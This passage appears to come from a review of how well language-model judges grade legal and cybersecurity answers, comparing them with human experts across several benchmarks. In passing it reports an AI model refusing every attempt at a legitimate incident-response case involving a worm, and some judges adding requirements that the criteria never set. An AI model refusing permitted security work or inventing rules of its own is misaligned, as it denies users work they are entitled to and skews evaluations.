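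References also go out of date. South Korea split its fire-safety code in two in 2022, so a judge using an answer key from 2021 would now mark some correct answers wrong. The judge's own knowledge can also be out of date. If it was trained on the old code, a correct reference may contradict what it learned.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied such conflicts by replacing the correct reference answers to short factual questions with other names or terms. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, or to someone who never played football. They told thirteen judges to grade by the reference provided, so an answer that matched the new reference should count as correct.

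Many judges did not grade by the reference when it had been replaced with a wrong answer. On science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without reasoning fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, about chance level. The version with reasoning fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell less when the replacement was plausible. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the planted reference. When Lee and colleagues instead planted a wrong answer that the judge itself treated as correct, the problem almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure as long as they agreed with the reference. More detailed instructions did not fix the problem.

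A judge that overrules a wrong reference helps its user, but the same tendency leads it to overrule a correct reference on a recent amendment or an obscure local exception, where a legal expert's answer is most valuable.

A judge may reward an answer for sounding like the reference. This is a particular concern in the fine-tuning study, where the training answers and the reference answers come from the same datasets. If resemblance earns points, supervised fine-tuning gains an advantage over KL-regularised fine-tuning that is unrelated to law. The warning about format in Vennemeyer and colleagues' prompts should help, but an instruction is weak protection. *GPBam* (2026), a German public-law benchmark, checks for this problem by also having its judges grade the reference itself, the reference for a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts.

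### Marking point by point

Itemised scoring replaces the single overall number with many small verdicts. The largest legal example here is a Chinese benchmark by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, with 649 tasks and 12,337 criteria, or about 19 per task. Legal experts first write a reference answer and then break down what a good answer needs into separate criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for mistakes. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and ordinary software does the sum:

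score = points for all criteria met / all positive points available

One of their examples concerns a car. The owner has mortgaged it to B, who registered the mortgage, and later handed it to C as a pledge. D has repaired it and is keeping it until someone pays the bill. Who gets paid first when the car is sold? The candidate answer says D, then B, then C, and explains the order in a few sentences. The judge marks it as follows:

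| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Says that D's lien is a statutory right and ranks ahead of earlier agreed security | 8 |
| Says that B's registered mortgage came before C's pledge, so B ranks ahead of C | 8 |
| Gives the order D, B, C | 10 |
| Cites Article 456 of the Civil Code on liens | 0 |
| Cites Article 415 on mortgages and pledges | 0 |
| Cites Articles 403 and 429 on how the two rights arise | 0 |
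| Sets out conclusion, legal basis and application clearly | 0 |
| Advises checking the order against complete records | 0 |
| Wrongly ranks the lien lower (negative points) | 0 |

The total is 26. If the five missed positive criteria were worth another 24 points, the answer would score 26/50, or 52%. That looks harsh for a correct answer with sound reasons, but a reader can see that the answer lost most of the points for missing citations and can decide whether a client would care.

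The example also shows how hard it is to write criteria that each test a single thing, as Chen and colleagues want. The first row tests both the lien's rank and whether it is statutory. In the English version, the answer says that the lien ranks first but never calls it statutory, but the judge still awarded all 8 points.

To test the judge, three legal experts scored answers by six models to 50 of the tasks. On average, the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, put 90% of the model pairs in the same order as the experts did. Because the experts used the same rubrics, this is evidence that the judge applies a rubric much as a lawyer would, but it provides little evidence about whether the rubrics reward good advice. The rubrics are also somewhat circular, because Chen and colleagues revised or dropped tasks on which a larger Qwen model failed to outscore a smaller one, which assumes that the larger model's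 answers are better.

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) start from the candidate answer instead of a list of criteria. Their judge reads a contract, a question and an answer, then splits the answer into self-contained pieces of information called "legal data points". It tags each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. The judge uses the contract as evidence, so it needs no reference answer.

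In their example, someone asks about the payment terms in a service agreement. The judge finds two correct points in the answer, one irrelevant point and one omission, namely that the provider may suspend its services if payment is late. The scores follow from the counts:

- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2/2 = 1
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2/3
- recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2/3

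The relevance score combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which is also 2/3 here.

On 170 questions about contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, the judge's correctness scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.70 and its relevance scores at 0.35. On the company's own contracts, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.37. Off-the-shelf judge metrics that used the same language model had correlations below 0.1 in every case. The 0.70 correlation is probably due in large part to 20 answers to which the researchers deliberately added errors, since nearly all the others were correct.

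Lawyers also agreed more on correctness when Enguehard and colleagues had them tag data points instead of rating whole answers. Their agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Splitting up an answer makes it easier to see whether each statement is true, but lawyers can still disagree about whether the statement is relevant to the client.

### What itemising loses

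A marking scheme that adds up points for separate criteria can miss faults in the answer as a whole. A legal argument can contain every required part and still fail, for example because the third paragraph contradicts the first. Points earned on some criteria can also offset an error that a lawyer would consider serious. An answer that cites all the right provisions but advises the client to miss a deadline may still score well unless the scheme includes a large penalty for that mistake.

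Like a reference answer, a list of criteria gives no credit for a correct point that nobody anticipated. It also rewards padding, because an answer that mentions every conceivable issue will meet more criteria than a focused one. LeMAJ counts irrelevant points against an answer, but a LexRubric task does so only if it includes a criterion that penalizes them.

When a marking scheme divides the score among many small criteria, each wrong verdict changes the total only slightly, but the errors average out only if they are independent. If a judge scores twenty criteria worth 5 points each and gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the total has a standard deviation of 5 × √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7 points out of 100. If the judge credits anything that sounds confident, its errors all raise the total, which can then be much further off.

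Good criteria are also expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 annotating 872 tasks, or roughly $177 each, and kept 649 of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether itemised scoring beats a holistic score when the judge has the same information. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe two earlier studies of the scripts they used. In the public law study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the instructor's grades when it worked through the solution piece by piece. In the criminal law study, adding up partial scores did not help Llama 3 and Mixtral, two older models that had neither a rubric nor a sample solution.

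## Agreement with legal experts

A test that compares a language-model judge with a legal expert is only as reliable as the expert's grades. If a second lawyer would have graded the same answer very differently, a judge that disagrees with the first lawyer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Munich, reported in Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024). Twenty-three people marked third-semester students' answers to a practice exam in administrative law about the withdrawal of a pub licence. Each marked ten of the 15 scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. Nearly all the markers had a doctorate in law, were working on one or had done well in a state exam. They had a model solution but no points scheme.

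On the German scale from 0 to 18, the lowest and highest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. One marker gave a script a 4, the lowest passing grade, and another gave it a 14. Four scripts had a failing average grade, yet 27 of their 61 individual grades were passes.

The figure of 6.47 is the gap between the highest and lowest of the 15 or 16 grades for a script, so it would grow if more people marked each script. It also overstates how much two markers typically differ. The standard deviation of the grades for one script averaged 1.85 points. If the grades follow a normal distribution, two markers picked at random would differ by an average of about 1.13 × 1.85, or 2.1 points, which is still more than a tenth of the scale.

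The markers disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. Eight people marked the same ten scripts, and their average grades ranged from 6.1 to about 10. But they also ranked the scripts differently. One marker gave two scripts their lowest grades from anyone and a third its highest. Hufeld warns against applying the results to the state exam, where papers are longer and markers may be more experienced.

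This disagreement limits how well any judge can do. Imagine an ideal judge that always gives the grade on which a very large panel of lawyers would settle. As a rough guide, its correlation with a single lawyer would be:

highest expected correlation = √(correlation between two lawyers)

Hufeld reports intraclass correlations of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.86 for three sets of five scripts. Even an ideal judge would therefore reach correlations of only about 0.71, 0.79 and 0.93 with a single lawyer's grades. The first limit would rise to 0.87 if researchers compared the same judge with the average of three lawyers. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many experts contributed to each grade.

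The three sets differ so much mainly because the scripts in some vary more in quality than in others. Average grades ran from 3.0 to 14.1 in the set with 0.86, but only from 3.5 to 8.7 in the set with 0.50. Markers disagreed about individual scripts to a similar extent in both sets, but scripts are easier to rank when their quality varies more. For the same reason, a judge's high correlation on a mixture of excellent and very poor answers is a poor guide to how it will do on answers from six fine-tuned versions of one base model, which are probably much closer in quality.

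### A points scheme makes lawyers more alike

A follow-up experiment at the same university tested whether a points scheme reduces the disagreement. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) had 14 people mark 16 scripts from another practice exam in administrative law. All 14 markers had the model solution, and eight also had a scheme that assigned points to each part of it.

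| | Without scheme | With scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 6 | 8 |
| Average grade | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |

The scheme cut the gap by 44% and left the average grade almost unchanged. The true effect is probably a little larger, because more markers used the scheme, which gave that group more chances of an extreme grade. For one weak script, the markers with the scheme all gave a 2 or a 3, while the others gave grades from 0 to 6.

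More agreement doesn't prove that the grades were better, because a marking scheme can also lead markers to the same questionable grade. Markers with the scheme came closer to the course leader's grades (0.73 points off on average, against 1.18 without it), but he had written the scheme. When a language-model judge and an expert use the same detailed scheme, part of their agreement likewise comes from the scheme, and two lawyers using it would also agree more with each other.

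### The Polish appeal chamber exam

The worst result for a language model judging legal answers comes from Poland. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must write a judgment in a made-up case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The official examining committee marked the three judgments. GPT-4o then marked them with the committee's criteria and a twelve-point answer key in its prompt.

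The first number in each cell is the committee's score and the second is GPT-4o's:

| Criterion and maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Legal language (5) | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
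| Vocabulary (2) | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Clarity (2) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| General style (1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark is 50. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed all three comfortably. Their scores for language and style were close, except for Bielik's legal language. Over the three scripts, about 78% of the difference between the committee's and GPT-4o's scores comes from the law and the facts, which are worth 60 of the 100 points. Ordinary disagreement between lawyers can't explain a gap of 28 points out of 30 on the same criterion for every script.

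The "flow of the logic" row is less clear than the others. Karp and colleagues use that label in their results, but in the judge's prompt the ten-point criterion is the precision and enforceability of the ruling. The committee and the judge may therefore have been scoring different things.

GPT-4o's error also varied from script to script. It scored GPT-4.1 51 points too high, Claude 60 and Bielik 77. GPT-4.1's lead over Bielik shrank from 29 points in the committee's scores to 3 in GPT-4o's, and Claude moved into first place. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not have corrected the comparison in the Polish exam. The judge in the Colombian benchmark also gave scores at the wrong level, but its ranking of the models was sound.

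Some of the errors that GPT-4o missed could be spotted without deep legal analysis. The committee found that all three models had handled the costs of the proceedings wrongly. The answer key gives the amount, 18,760 zloty, and the side that has to pay it, but GPT-4o's comments on the three scripts never mention costs. GPT-4.1 had a panel of several members decide a case that called for only one, a point the answer key also covers. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o's main criticisms of construction were untidy sections and inconsistent headings.

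The study covers only three scripts on one case, each with a single committee grade. The committee knew that language models had written the scripts, although its members said that this didn't influence them. There were no scripts by human candidates, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have scored a good judgment higher than these bad ones. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before two of the models it marked, and much stronger judges now exist. The results are good evidence that a judge can fail badly even with the right answers in its prompt, but weak evidence of how often current judges do.

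### One wrong paragraph number

The Polish case depended on Article 107 of the Public Procurement Law. A contracting authority had rejected a company's bid, which included an incomplete document. According to the answer key, the company should win its appeal because paragraph 2 required the authority to ask for the missing material first. Paragraph 3 bans later additions to documents, but according to the key, the ban didn't apply because the incomplete document was unrelated to the criteria for comparing the bids.

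Bielik's answer relied on paragraph 3, which the committee considered a misidentification of the central legal question. Because of this and the lack of any real interpretation, the committee gave the answer 0 out of 30 for legal provisions. GPT-4o identified the same mistake but called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points.

Both assessments are understandable. The mistake barely changes the text, since "Article 107(3)" and "Article 107(2)" differ by one digit and the sentences around them can sound equally professional. For a lawyer, the digit determines whether the company gets a second chance or loses the contract, and all the reasoning that Bielik bases on the wrong paragraph fails too. An invented provision is worse because it can't support any conclusion. The committee found non-existent articles in Claude's judgment, while GPT-4o described Claude's provisions as "correctly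 referenced".

Lawyers don't treat every faulty citation this severely. Strecker and colleagues describe some markers who find it unforgivable if a student leaves out the exact paragraph and sentence of a provision, and others who hardly mind. Incomplete citations are partly a matter of taste, unlike citations that reverse the outcome.

A marking scheme can specify which errors are that serious. Strecker and colleagues suggest listing them for each exam and either deducting points for them or letting the marker override the total. The Polish exam has a similar rule that a fundamental error means failure, whatever the total. Karp and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o omits this rule, so the judge was not instructed to treat any mistake as grounds for automatic failure.

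### Better results elsewhere

Other studies of language-model judges on legal answers report much better agreement. For BenGER, the German benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, three people graded a subset of the solutions independently and blind. According to *GPBam*, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the human grades and a kappa of 0.60. Given how much German markers disagree with one another, 0.76 may be close to the highest correlation a judge could reach. But METEOR, a word-overlap metric, had already reached about 0.72 on BenGER's exam solutions. If both figures are based on the same solutions, the judge was only slightly better than METEOR.

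*GPBam* also describes how three benchmarks outside Germany check their judges. OAB-Bench uses 105 questions from the Brazilian bar exam, and its judge applies the official marking guidelines. The scores given by a leading model correlated strongly with those given by human examiners. GreekBarBench covers five areas of the Greek bar exam and scores facts, cited articles and analysis separately. Experts marked the passages relevant to each of these three parts, and rubrics based on the passages brought the judge's scores closer to those of human graders. LEXam has 2,841 open questions from Swiss law exams and uses several judges together, which experts validated.

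The GreekBarBench result fits the Polish one well. Karp and colleagues also had a separate criterion for legal provisions, worth almost a third of the points, and it didn't help. With such a criterion, the judge still has to work out which provisions matter, whereas marked passages show where to look.

The highest figure comes from Kevin Cope and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5's scores correlated with professors' grades at American law schools at up to 0.93. This is the study's best result rather than a typical one. The correlation also doesn't show whether GPT-5 graded more harshly or more leniently than the professors.

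### Close grades in the wrong order

Strecker and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. Human markers and two grading systems marked the 16 scripts. DeepWrite, a research project at the University of Passau, assesses a script as a whole, while KlausurenKIste, a start-up, goes through it paragraph by paragraph. Each system ran with GPT-4o and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without the points scheme. Across these setups, the systems' marks differed from the average human mark by an average of 1.57 to 3.79 points.

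Strecker and colleagues report these distances but no correlations. For two of the combinations they print every grade, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations with the human average:

| System and model | Scheme | Average distance in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWrite, GPT-4o | no | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| DeepWrite, GPT-4o | yes | 2.50 | 0.84 |
| KlausurenKIste, Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 3.79 | −0.06 |
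| KlausurenKIste, Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 1.57 | 0.84 |

The scheme moved GPT-4o's grades further from the human markers' grades, but it clearly improved the correlation between them. Without the scheme, GPT-4o gave nearly every script a middling grade, and most scripts deserved one. However, it gave only a 7 to the best script, which the human markers gave 14.25, and a 6 to a script they gave 2. With the scheme, it was too generous overall, but it recognised the best script and gave it a 15.

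A judge that gave every script a 6 would have been off by 2.57 points on average. GPT-4o with the scheme had almost the same average error, though its grades were far more informative. The correlation is therefore a better guide than the average error for comparing fine-tuning methods.

Without the points scheme, Gemini's grades had a correlation of about zero with the human grades, and it gave the best script a 3. With the scheme, the same model in the same system reached 0.84, as good as any of the others. The exact correlations could easily change, because the sample is only 16 scripts and the calculation covers one run of each combination. Still, the size of the increase suggests that a points scheme can determine whether a judge is usable at all.

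Strecker and colleagues conclude that a language model can already grade more objectively than one average person without a marking scheme. The best runs scattered less around the human average than the individual human markers did. But the researchers picked those runs after seeing which ones came closest, and someone marking a new exam could not know in advance which combination to use. Grades that stay near the middle also scatter less, whether or not they are right.

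Agreement among several judges calls for similar caution. Universität Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* compare human and automatic grades for scripts from an exam course. The automatic graders rarely differed from one another by more than 3 points, while differences involving a human grade reached 8. The automatic graders may agree more closely because they share the same tendencies, so their agreement doesn't show that they are more reliable than people.

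### Why the results differ so much

No study has varied the judge, the marking scheme, the length of the answers and the country one at a time, so any explanation has to rely on comparisons between studies that differ in several ways at once.

The marking scheme is the best-supported explanation for differences in agreement with experts, because Strecker and colleagues and the *GradeLegal* study both changed it while keeping the scripts the same. Results for DeCE, a method that checks an answer against criteria taken from the reference answer, also support this explanation. *GPBam* reports that DeCE's correlation with expert judgment is 0.78, compared with 0.35 for ordinary pointwise scoring. The Polish exam is the exception, since GPT-4o had both criteria and an answer key. However, the key listed the right conclusions without the number of points for each.

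The strength of the judge is probably the next most important factor. The best results used GPT-5 or other leading models as judges, and the worst used GPT-4o. Newer models aren't always stronger judges, though. In *GradeLegal*, the Qwen models that didn't write out their reasoning graded badly, and the fine-tuning study's judge was very probably one of them.

Judges should be less reliable on longer answers because there is more to overlook. LEXam's reference answers average 247 words, compared with 7,080 in *GPBam*. The candidate answers in the fine-tuning study are much closer in length to LEXam's, which is a point in the study's favour. But longer answers usually also involve more legal issues and can be structured more freely, and none of the studies separates these effects.

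Questions with several defensible answers are hard for both people and language-model judges to score. Yu and Shao, in *Semantic Evaluation of Legal Essay Reasoning with Transfer-Learned LLMs*, avoid this problem by comparing essays from Taiwan's bar exam with each other instead of with a fixed answer. Legal professionals vote for the better of two essays, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns the votes into a ranking. Yu and Shao argue that the quality of an essay often depends more on choosing a defensible line of argument and following it through than on reaching a set conclusion. A judge with one reference answer can't easily reward that. Strecker and colleagues found that students' answers rarely depart completely from the model solution, and they propose that the software identify the ones that do and pass them to a person.

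The effect of country and language is the hardest to assess. GPT-5 matched human assistants on a German public-law exam, so good agreement is possible outside English and outside American law. A judge would still be expected to do worse on Polish procurement law, because it was probably trained on far more American law. Its record in one legal system is little help in predicting its reliability in another, because the provisions it must recognise are different.

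A published correlation can't replace a check on the answers at hand. For the fine-tuning study, that check could be fairly small. Two or three lawyers would grade the same sample of answers from all six methods, without knowing which method produced which answer. Their grades would show how closely the judge agrees with them and how closely they agree with one another. Until someone does that, the exam studies are the best available indication of how the judge performs in law, and they give little reason to trust its individual scores.

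## Agreement with cybersecurity experts

A long security answer usually contains details that are either right or wrong. If a company asks how to deal with a known software flaw, anyone can look up the flaw's identifier, the affected versions and the setting that switches off the vulnerable feature. Ordinary software can check many of these details without a judge model. But only searching for the right identifier can lead it to accept a wrong answer, because the answer may mention the identifier only to dismiss it.

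The rest of the answer is advice, which should suit the system it is for. Public databases give each vulnerability a single severity score, which often reflects the worst case. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* includes a test that uses real vulnerabilities that security experts had rescored for particular products. A flaw that usually has a high impact may do little harm to a service that runs with few privileges. A reference answer that gives the general severity would then be wrong for that service's owner.

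Security references can also go out of date within days. In December 2021, the developers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, released version 2.15.0 to fix a severe vulnerability, but soon released 2.16.0 because the first fix was incomplete. A reference answer written between the two releases would recommend the wrong version.

Sensitive content is another complication. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disk image of a hacked server and asked for incident reports and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, which involved a worm in a software package. It was also one of the study's three judges. The other models' scores on that case are averages over all three judges, so Claude apparently graded answers to a case it had refused to work on. If a judge gave lower scores to answers because they contained attack code,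 that would be harder to notice than a refusal.

### How far security experts agree with each other

There is much less evidence on agreement with experts in cybersecurity than in law. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, studied the reports that security operations centres write about alerts on a company's network. They built a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One outside expert and one of the researchers then used it to rate ten real reports on a five-point scale. The two raters agreed on whether a report broadly met an item for more than 60% of the items, and reworded the items they disagreed on.

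That leaves a good deal of disagreement between two experienced people, but some checklist items are very open to interpretation. One item is whether the report interprets the event "in line with the on-site operational context". Experts may also disagree about what a report should contain. One reviewer of the checklist objected that prescribing concrete response actions isn't a security operations centre's job, while several interviewed practitioners wanted clear, prioritised next steps. One expert could therefore like an answer that ends with a list of commands, while another finds it presumptuous.

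### Narrow criteria

Experts agree more easily on narrow questions. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) examined penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses. An AI agent running on GPT-4.1 attacked a practice network of five Windows machines. The researchers divided the requirements for a good test into a tree of smaller ones, down to yes-or-no criteria such as whether the agent had left a certain machine alone. They report that human graders with similar skills never disagreed about the same test.

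The judge models had to apply the same criteria by searching a log of the agent's actions, with an average of 138 tool calls per test. Caldwell and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guessed at random scored 0.49. Five of the 13 judges show how uneven the results were:

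| Judge | Overall | Objectives reached | Operational security | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Operational security here means working without drawing attention or causing needless disruption. Claude 3.5 Haiku was very poor at judging it, but its overall score looks respectable because criteria about objectives make up most of the rubric. The figures come from only three penetration tests, so those for individual categories could easily change with more data.

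Some errors came from misunderstanding cybersecurity terms. One criterion prohibited brute-forcing credentials, by which the experts meant trying many passwords against a live login, but some judges also failed the agent for cracking captured password hashes offline. Other judges added requirements of their own. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, failed an agent for scanning too little under a criterion that only prohibited repeated scans. More precise wording of the criteria fixed both kinds of error. Several open-weight models made a different error, concluding that no forbidden account had been attacked after reading only a handful of log entries.

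*SecRespond* uses criteria almost as narrow but scores them numerically. Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each about one problem, such as a scheduled task that restarts a hidden mining program. A report can earn up to 3 points for detecting the problem, with evidence and the right cause, and up to 2 for a correct and complete repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each score every checkpoint, and the final score is the average of the three models' scores.

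To test these scores, Wang, Chen and colleagues had a security expert grade 60 checkpoints for ten model runs each, without seeing the judges' scores. Between the judges' scores and the expert's, the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.94 and the Pearson correlation was 0.96. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report that 98% of the judges' scores were within one point of the expert's, but on a scale of 0 to 2, two people who picked scores at random would be that close 78% of the time.

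Even so, a QWK of 0.94 is higher than any of the legal results. This is probably mainly because the checkpoints specify what to look for and limit the judge to a few possible scores. The judges were also three of the strongest models available, and averaging their scores removes some of their individual errors. Any two of them gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints. With only one expert, it is impossible to tell how much of the judges' remaining disagreement with that expert a second expert would have shared.

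### Choosing the better of two answers

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* tests CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models from IBM Research, on 115 questions written by experts. The questions are spread fairly evenly over threat intelligence, vulnerabilities, network security, enterprise security and the risks of command-line instructions, with 16 general questions. For each pair of answers, the judge, o3, could choose either one, call a tie or reject both. Its instructions put factual accuracy first, followed by qualities such as helpfulness and completeness.

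Each comparison ran twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A win earned 3 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. If o3 picked the first answer both times, each model earned 3 points, so neither gained an advantage.

The paper reports that o3 agreed with the experts' preferences in 80% of cases when it had only the question and the answers. Agreement rose to over 90% when o3 also had documents containing the information needed to answer, so the documents removed at least half of the disagreements. This is good evidence that a strong judge benefits from having the relevant facts. However, the paper's description of the check omits the number of comparisons and how often the experts agreed with each other. Agreement may also have been higher because CyberPal 2.0 beat its rivals by a large margin in every category, and a judge and an expert will agree more often when one answer is clearly better.

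None of this validates a score from 1 to 100. Three invented graders show why:

| Grader | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80 | 60 | A | 20 |
| First judge | 95 | 93 | A | 2 |
| Second judge | 40 | 10 | A | 30 |

Both judges agree with the expert about which answer is better, but the first would pass both answers at almost any pass mark, while the second would fail both. The gap between the two answers' scores matters too, because averaging scores over many questions also averages these gaps. A judge could pick the better answer on 90% of questions and still greatly understate the difference between two systems.

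The task is also different. In pairwise comparison, the judge can see that one answer includes a step that the other lacks. When scoring answers separately, GPT-5 in Landesberg's experiment often gave tied scores to chatbot answers that it could tell apart side by side. The agreement of over 90% was also achieved by o3 with a set of documents, while the fine-tuning study used a much smaller judge and gave it a reference answer instead.

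Pairwise verdicts are also less informative when the two systems are close. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained two successive versions of a model that explains what a computer script does and whether it is malicious. People compared the versions' summaries of about 215 short scripts without knowing which version wrote each summary. They preferred the older version 46.3% of the time and the newer one 44.9%, and rated the rest as equal.

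Six judge models compared the same summaries but could not call a tie. Three favoured the older version and three the newer one. The most uneven result came from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, which preferred the older version 56.2% of the time. With 215 comparisons, chance alone would fairly often produce a split that uneven, so the judges' disagreement may be mostly noise. The win rates also don't show whether the judges and the people preferred the same summaries, because a model and a person could each split their votes evenly and still disagree on every comparison.

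### One score for the whole answer

*SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of security questions, uses a procedure much closer to that of the fine-tuning study. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 3,087 short-answer questions with a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt contains the question, a standard answer worth full marks, the model's answer and an instruction to grade by the differences between the two answers. It doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a given difference. Jing and colleagues checked a random "mini-batch" of the grader's output and concluded that it graded fairly, but they don't report the sample size or an agreement figure.

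At least one of the published scores looks suspicious. Llama-3-70B averaged 69.5 out of 100 on the Chinese questions but only 20.6 on the English ones, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 73.1 in English. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know that much less about security, so something may have gone wrong when it answered the questions or when the judge graded its answers. Only about 80 questions are in English, so the low score barely affects the overall average. A human-graded sample from each language would probably have revealed the problem.

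Mishra and colleagues went further with AutoSec-RAN by checking their judge against others. After Google's Gemma-4-31B had graded 313 answers about attacks on mobile networks, two Qwen models graded them again with the same prompt and weights:

| Judge | Average score | Answers that reached the pass mark of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.713 | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.728 | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 74.4% |

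The judges ordered the answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.80. The two Qwen judges agreed with each other about as well as they did with Gemma. All three also ranked the six question types in the same order by average score.

Gemma and the smaller Qwen model differ by only 0.015 in their average scores but by 22 percentage points in the share of answers they pass. Mishra and colleagues intend the pass mark to be the lowest quality that a trained analyst would find useful, so the share of answers that count as useful is about half with one judge and about three quarters with the other.

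One example suggests that even Gemma, the strictest judge, may be too lenient. The fine-tuned model identified an attack as man-in-the-middle, in which someone intercepts traffic between two parties. According to the reference answer, it was spoofing, in which the attacker sends traffic under a false identity. Gemma gave the answer 0.70 for correctness and 0.77 overall, so the answer passed. An analyst who trusted it could start by looking for the wrong kind of attack.

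Gemma also wrote the question-and-answer pairs used to train the fine-tuned model, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. It gave the lowest average score of the three judges, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison included no other candidate model that could reveal such a preference. Mishra and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with those of security experts, but they list this as future work.

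Experts assessed the evaluations written by LLM judges in *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis*, a study presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Several judges had compared a candidate model's summaries with expert-curated ones, using a dataset of more than 1,000 harmless and malicious scripts. The abstract lists self-preference and the choice of prompt as influences on a judge's quality, but doesn't state which judges experts rated highest or how large these effects are. Rating an evaluation is also different from checking a score, since a judge can give sensible reasons for an inaccurate score, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the Thai bar exam.

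### What is still missing

No published study appears to have compared experts' scores for long security answers with a judge's single score from 1 to 100. *SecRespond* comes closest, but its judges score small checkpoints. Okada and colleagues built a judge for security reports that combines a quick reading with a more detailed one. They report that it reflects veteran practitioners' views better than earlier methods such as G-Eval, but it also works through a checklist.

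Some findings from law should apply to security because they depend little on the subject. A judge can be too strict and still rank answers well, and its correlation with experts will look better if the answers range from excellent to terrible. Detailed marking schemes should also help, as they did in the German law exams. But the amount of agreement can't be assumed to be the same in security as in law. The fine-tuning study's judge might do better in security than on German law exams because more of each answer can be checked, or worse because the facts have changed since its training.

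It is also unclear how good the reference answers are. The fine-tuning study's bibliography entry for Swaption2009's threat-intelligence dataset doesn't show who wrote the answers or whether an expert checked them.

It matters who wrote the reference answers, because a language model can write them too. For the test set in *AutoMalDesc*, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries using records of what each script did when run in isolation. Experts checked whether the scripts were correctly labelled as malicious or harmless, which is much less work than checking every sentence of a summary. If the threat-intelligence reference answers were written in a similar way, a high score would partly measure how closely a fine-tuned model resembles another language model. A security expert could read a few dozen of these answers to get a first impression of their quality before anyone spends money on testing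 the judge.

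## Systematic errors in judge scores

Averaging a judge's scores over several hundred questions removes most of the random error but not the systematic errors, which favour the same kind of answer every time. If a judge overrates long answers, for example, a training method that makes a model wordier will look better than it is, however many questions are used.

### How to show that a judge is biased

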